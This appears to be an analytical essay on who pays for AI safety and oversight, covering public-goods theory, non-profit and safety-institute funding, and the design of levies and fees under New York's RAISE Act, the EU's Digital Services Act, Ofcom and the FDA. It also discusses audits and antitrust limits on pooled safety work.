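Staff who could earn more at a frontier developer contribute the difference in pay, which appears in no budget. Suppose METR's 25 technical staff could each earn $500,000 a year more at a frontier developer. Together they would be giving up $12.5 million a year, which is more than METR spent in 2024. EleutherAI's early volunteers also contributed their time. These organisations may therefore look efficient partly because their staff and volunteers bear some of the cost. That would be evidence that these people care about AI safety, not that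 the organisations can do the work with fewer resources.

Specialisation is an advantage in some cases. METR has spent years measuring what AI agents can do, and it can use the same methods on every company's models. It has also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses. A developer would have to train its own staff and build its own system to get the same results.

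The pool of AI safety specialists is small, and they move between organisations. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist in 2024 and is now on METR's technical staff. Paul Christiano, a Redwood director until June 2023, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. When specialists leave a non-profit, their new employers benefit from expertise that its donors helped to pay for.

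The prediction that large actors carry a disproportionate share fails if small actors contribute more because they are better at the work. In independent testing, for example, organisations that build no frontier models have an advantage because they are neutral, and they are almost always smaller than the developers.

### Redefining "large" after the fact

The four explanations affect the hypothesis in different ways.

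| Explanation | Where it fits best | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger concern | Anthropic's early years, METR, Redwood and their donors | Contradicts it if size means income; could support it if researchers measure concern separately |
| Private benefits | Britain, Canada and Singapore | Weakens it, because contributors get something in return |
| Low cost or neutrality | METR's study of four companies | Counts against it, because size is not the cause |
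| Someone else's money | The non-profits | Removes some counterexamples, but does not show that large developers pay more |

Concern is the riskiest explanation to use because it can fit any result. Olson and Zeckhauser's definition of the larger ally assumes that the allies' preferences are already known. If researchers instead infer those preferences from who contributed most, the biggest contributor always counts as "large" and no result could disprove the hypothesis.

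The level of concern inferred from the model cannot explain why Britain pays more than the United States. In the model, Britain must care 7.7 times as much as the United States for both to contribute. Britain's budget is $88 million and the United States' is $11 million, but the calculation would still give 7.7 if the two budgets were reversed.

Olson and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by measuring size by national income instead of inferring it from contributions. They predicted that larger allies would spend more only "when other things are equal", so anyone who attributes an exception to unequal conditions should say what was unequal and measure it independently of the contribution. For NATO's front-line states, a border with Russia is one such measure. For AI, researchers could use opinion surveys or a government's own risk assessments.

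The explanations also predict different responses if Congress raises the American centre's budget from $11 million to the $28 million that the administration has requested. States that regard the institutes' work as a pure public good should cut their own spending by almost $17 million in total, while states that pay mainly for expertise, influence and access should hardly change their budgets.

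## Levies and size-based fees for AI oversight

A government can charge AI developers for the cost of overseeing them instead of relying on voluntary contributions. If each developer owes a fixed share of an agency's costs, none can lower its bill by waiting for the others to pay. New York will be able to charge the largest AI developers this way from January 2027, and the European Commission already charges large online platforms. Such schemes usually exempt small firms, so the law makes the largest firms pay nearly all of the cost.

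### What compulsory payment changes

In the earlier example, an actor with an income of 100 chose to give 15.6 to a public good, and an actor with 90 chose to give 5.6. The table shows what they would pay if a government taxed each of them the same amount and spent the money on the same good.

| Tax on each | Larger actor pays in all | Smaller actor pays in all | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 (15.6% of income) | 5.6 (6.2%) | 21.1 |
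| 5 | 15.6 (15.6%) | 5.6 (6.2%) | 21.1 |
| 10 | 12.0 (12.0%) | 10.0 (11.1%) | 22.0 |

A tax of 5 on each actor changes nothing, because each cuts its voluntary contribution by 5. A tax of 10 is more than the smaller actor would have chosen to pay, and it can't cut its contribution below zero, so the burden becomes nearly even. A levy therefore changes how actors share the cost only if it exceeds what the reluctant payers would have given anyway.

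A levy for AI oversight would probably displace little of the money that AI companies give to voluntary safety funds. Companies might give less if they had to pay a levy, but an agency that reviews incident reports is a poor substitute for the grants those funds make to outside researchers.

A levy with fixed shares is a form of marginal cost sharing, like NATO's funding of its pipelines and depots, so it can also make companies want more oversight. A company that pays 35% of an agency's costs gains from each extra dollar of oversight that is worth more than 35 cents to it.

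The comparison with NATO is imperfect because legislators set an agency's budget and companies can only lobby them. A company that pays 35% of the cost but expects 10% of the benefit has good reason to lobby for a smaller agency. An exempt company has no such reason unless a bigger agency would impose more duties on it.

### How to build a levy

Lawmakers have to settle four things:

- the recoverable cost, which is the spending that the agency may charge for;
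- the base, such as revenue, profit or users, which determines how payers divide that cost;
- the threshold, below which a firm pays nothing;
- the cap, which is the most that any one firm can owe.

Suppose an agency costs $60 million a year and oversees three firms with revenues of $70 billion, $40 billion and $0.4 billion. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | $70 billion firm | $40 billion firm | $0.4 billion firm | Uncollected |
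|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| By revenue, no threshold | 38.0 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| By revenue, $0.5 billion threshold | 38.2 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, capped at 0.05% of revenue | 35.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| By profit, same threshold, largest firm makes a loss | 0 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |

If firms split the cost equally, it would take 5% of the smallest firm's revenue and 0.03% of the largest firm's. Charging firms in proportion to revenue removes this disparity even without a threshold, since every firm then pays about 0.05% of its revenue.

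The threshold saves the smallest firm about $217,000 and adds that amount to the other two firms' combined bills, which hardly affects them. The effect would be much larger if there were many small firms. With a hundred firms of $0.4 billion each, exempting them all would raise the largest firm's bill from $28 million to $38.2 million.

A threshold also creates a jump in fees. If the smallest firm's revenue rose from $0.49 billion to $0.51 billion, its bill would go from nothing to about $277,000. The agency could avoid this by charging every firm only for revenue above $0.5 billion, and the firm would then owe about $5,500.

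Basing a levy on profit is risky because when the largest firm makes a loss, the second has to pay for the whole agency, which nearly triples its bill. A company can report an enormous loss mainly because investors value it more highly, as Anthropic's accounts showed. Capping fees at a share of profit could instead leave the agency short of money. If the second firm made a profit of $8 billion and the cap were 0.05% of profit, the agency could collect only $4 million of the $60 million it needs.

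Whether the levy pays for a public good depends on which costs the law lets the agency recover. Suppose the agency spends $20 million on research that any developer can use and $40 million on checking the three firms' own models. If it can recover only the cost of checking, the firms pay for supervision of the risks they create, and taxpayers pay for the shared research.

### Fees that regulators already charge

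#### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission charges a yearly fee to recover the cost of supervising online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The fee depends on each service's average number of monthly users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on two rulings. Only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU owe it, and no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The Commission charged about €45 million in total for 2023.

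These sums are small for the companies. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is less than 0.01% of its revenue.

Meta and TikTok still went to court, complaining that the method burdened profitable firms while exempting loss-making ones, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The complaint has some merit, because a platform with many users needs just as much supervision in a year when it loses money. If the loss reduces its fee to zero, the other platforms have to cover its share.

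In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions. The court held that a method this essential belonged in a delegated act, a more general kind of EU rule. It found no error in the duty to pay, and it kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

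Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings left open whether it was fair to measure users with data from outside companies. A fee based on users depends on an accurate count. It would also suit AI badly, since a model with few users can still be dangerous.

#### Ofcom and the drug regulator

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges providers fees based on revenue under the Online Safety Act 2023. A provider owes a fee if its worldwide revenue from services covered by the Act is at least £250 million, unless its revenue from British users is below £10 million. Ofcom estimated that the fee would be 0.02% to 0.03% of that worldwide revenue. At 0.025%, a provider with £10 billion would pay £2.5 million and one at the £250 million threshold would pay £62,500. A loss-making provider pays the same as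 a profitable one with equal revenue.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges mainly by product. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million for a new drug application that included clinical data, and an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved drug in the fee programme. These fees raise well over $1 billion a year and cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs.

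Per-product fees rise with the regulator's workload, but they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $4.7 million application fee is 4.7% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million and less than 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Partly for this reason, a company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee for its first application waived. A fee for each new AI model would have the same drawback and might also discourage developers from replacing an old model with a safer one.

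### Who pays for AI oversight

#### New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and charges large frontier developers for its oversight office. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a large frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The state will charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law.

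The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose ten developers with combined revenue of $1 trillion had to cover $10 million. If they split it equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, a developer that earned $400 billion would pay $4 million, and one that earned $1 billion would pay $10,000, a hundredth of what it would pay under an equal split.

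The office belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, which already charges other industries:

- Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.
- Cryptocurrency firms pay according to the value of the currency they hold for customers and the number of transactions they carry out. Both measures sort firms into small, medium and large, as CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* explains.

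The department could copy either approach, for instance by using revenue or computing capacity. It has the power to make rules under the Act, and the European rulings suggest that it should publish its method as a general rule before sending bills.

New York's billing system for cryptocurrency firms would also be useful. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process* describes four quarterly bills based on the estimated budget and a later correction to match the actual cost. This ensures that the office covers its costs without collecting more than it spends.

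National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a compliance guide, tells developers to prepare for assessment payments but gives no amount. The state budget contains $10.4 million to carry out the law, including computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a news report in Russian. Developers could owe more or less than this in total, since the budget may not match the costs that the office can recover.

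The office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the office had just made its first full-time appointment, though other staff in the department were already working on the law. Its costs will rise if New York expands its duties. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models.

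New York's levy does not fund the university centre that the state is setting up to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its research could help developers everywhere. So far, New York requires companies to fund only the office, whose work looks less like a public good because much of it will consist of checking the companies that pay for it.

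The levy may not survive. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the Act could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

#### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent safety audits of developers with revenue above $500 million. Each developer pays for its own audit. The cost depends more on the developer's models and procedures than on its sales, so the smallest companies covered pay the largest share of their revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, a developer just above the threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue, while one that earned $400 billion would pay 0.0005%.

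California's main law on frontier AI has the same $500 million threshold but no levy for oversight. Two bills from 2025 would have charged certifiers and auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, private organisations would have certified AI models, and the state's attorney general could have charged those organisations for the cost of approving and supervising them. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee.

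Certifiers and auditors that are charged a fee can pass it on to developers by raising their prices. But a developer that never hires an auditor would pay nothing, and under a voluntary scheme such as SB 813's, the least careful developers are the most likely to stay out.

#### A federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create two classes of developer. The test for each class covers three years.

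| | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also face assessments by federally licensed organisations. The government could raise the thresholds for these requirements by regulation, which would exempt more developers, but only Congress could lower them.

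#### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission charges platforms a fee under the Digital Services Act, but the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no similar fee for developers of general-purpose AI models. The EU budget funds the AI Office and national governments fund their own authorities, so taxpayers bear most of the cost of supervision. Developers of some high-risk systems have to pay outside bodies to certify those systems, and the Act requires lower certification fees for smaller firms.

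### What the exemption costs and protects

Thresholds exempt small firms by law. In the 1966 model, a small actor that contributes nothing does so by choice, because that serves its interests. Under the RAISE Act, a small developer has no share to pay, although it may still benefit if oversight prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry.

#### Small in revenue, large in risk

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law replaced that threshold, a rough measure of the risk a company creates, with one based on revenue, which measures what the company can pay.

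Under the amended RAISE Act, a start-up that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money on training frontier models and earns $100 million a year owes no levy and does not have to publish a safety framework. The original New York test would have covered it, and so would the lower tier of the federal bill.

A threshold based on the previous year's revenue will tend to miss companies when they are growing fastest. If the amended law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the levy that year because its 2024 revenue was only $386 million, yet by December 2025 it had the equivalent of over a million advanced AI chips.

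#### Fees and duties are separate costs

The case for exempting small firms is much stronger for compliance work than for fees. In the worked example, the smallest firm's share of the agency's budget was $217,000, or 0.05% of its revenue. If it also had to spend $4 million a year on writing a safety framework, testing against it and reporting the results, that would add about 1% of revenue. The $70 billion firm could spend ten times as much on the same duties and still use less than 0.06% of its revenue. Simplifying small developers' duties would therefore do more to protect them from an unfair burden than waiving their fee.

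Exempting small developers from all safety duties would be dangerous, however, because people who want to misuse AI can turn to the model with the weakest safeguards. New York partly avoids this problem by using separate tests for fees and duties. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million pays no levy, but it must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

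Enforcement is less even because the main penalties in the New York State Senate's text, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face these fines. DWT notes that companies that only use or build on other developers' models are mostly outside the Act.

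#### Dependence on the largest payer

An agency that collects most of its budget from one company might hesitate to punish it. In the worked example, the largest firm pays 64% of the agency's costs. The risk depends on the type of levy. If the agency charged a fixed 0.0545% of revenue and the largest firm left its jurisdiction, the agency's income would fall from $60 million to $21.8 million. If the agency instead recovered a fixed cost, the second firm's bill would rise to $60 million and the agency would lose no income. New York's system recovers a fixed cost, which protects the regulator's income but gives the remaining firms a reason to complain.

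A regulator can also become dependent in a subtler way, by negotiating with the companies that fund it. The FDA's fees need renewal every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the drug industry, including deadlines for its reviews. This gives drug companies some influence over the work they pay for. A legislature can limit such influence over an AI regulator by setting the regulator's budget and duties itself and using the levy only to collect the money.

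Dependence on developers' money is probably a greater danger with audits than with levies, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The federal bill would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, though the developer could still pay for the audit. It would also require the licensed organisations to report their funding sources. A stronger safeguard would be a common fund that developers pay into and the regulator uses to hire auditors.

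#### Who pays in the end

Large developers may pass a levy on to their customers. If the levy were 0.0545% of revenue, passing on the full cost would add about one cent to a $20 monthly subscription. The effect on ordinary users would be negligible, even if the agency cost ten times as much.

Some of those customers are small AI companies that build products on large developers' models, so an exempt company may still pay a little towards the levy. But if an exempt rival offers a similar model, a large developer could lose business by raising its price, so its shareholders would bear more of the cost. A firm also can't easily pass on the cost of an audit or a safety framework that its competitors don't have to pay for.

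### Antitrust and voluntary pooling

Developers could try to share costs without a levy by pooling money, computers or staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared computing for safety work as one way companies could cooperate, and notes that it would support smaller developers. Under such an agreement, a large company would openly bear some of the cost of a small one's testing.

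American antitrust law makes companies cautious about such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that many safety projects might well survive this test, but that fear of an investigation can still deter companies from starting them.

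OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may have been one reason. If so, the law discouraged testing before release, which is more useful because flaws are easier to fix then.

The legal risk varies with what the companies share:

- Joint research is fairly safe. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, ensures that courts judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss.
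- Information about cyber threats has an antitrust exemption under a 2015 law. It might cover some exchanges between AI companies, but Felstead thinks Congress should say so expressly.
- An agreement to pause development is the most exposed, because a court could see it as rivals agreeing to limit output. The law on research ventures excludes such agreements.

Antitrust law therefore gives the least protection to agreements to pause, even though voluntary sharing would be most valuable there because it would spread a cost that otherwise falls on one company. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such agreements when developers discover a specific danger, as long as the pause is temporary and open to review.

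Guidance from regulators would be quicker. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead recommends restoring them with explicit protection for AI safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, although he considers this more onerous. It would burden a small developer more than a large one with its own antitrust lawyers.

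Voluntary pools warrant some suspicion because large developers could design a shared safety standard that only they can afford to meet, or refuse to admit a promising competitor. Felstead does not argue for a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, and notes that the industry already shows signs of concentration.

A compulsory levy avoids most of these problems because the state sets each developer's share, and the developers do not have to agree on anything. They would still have to decide separately how to recover the money. If they agreed to add the same surcharge to their prices, even to fund a safety agency, a court could treat it as price fixing.
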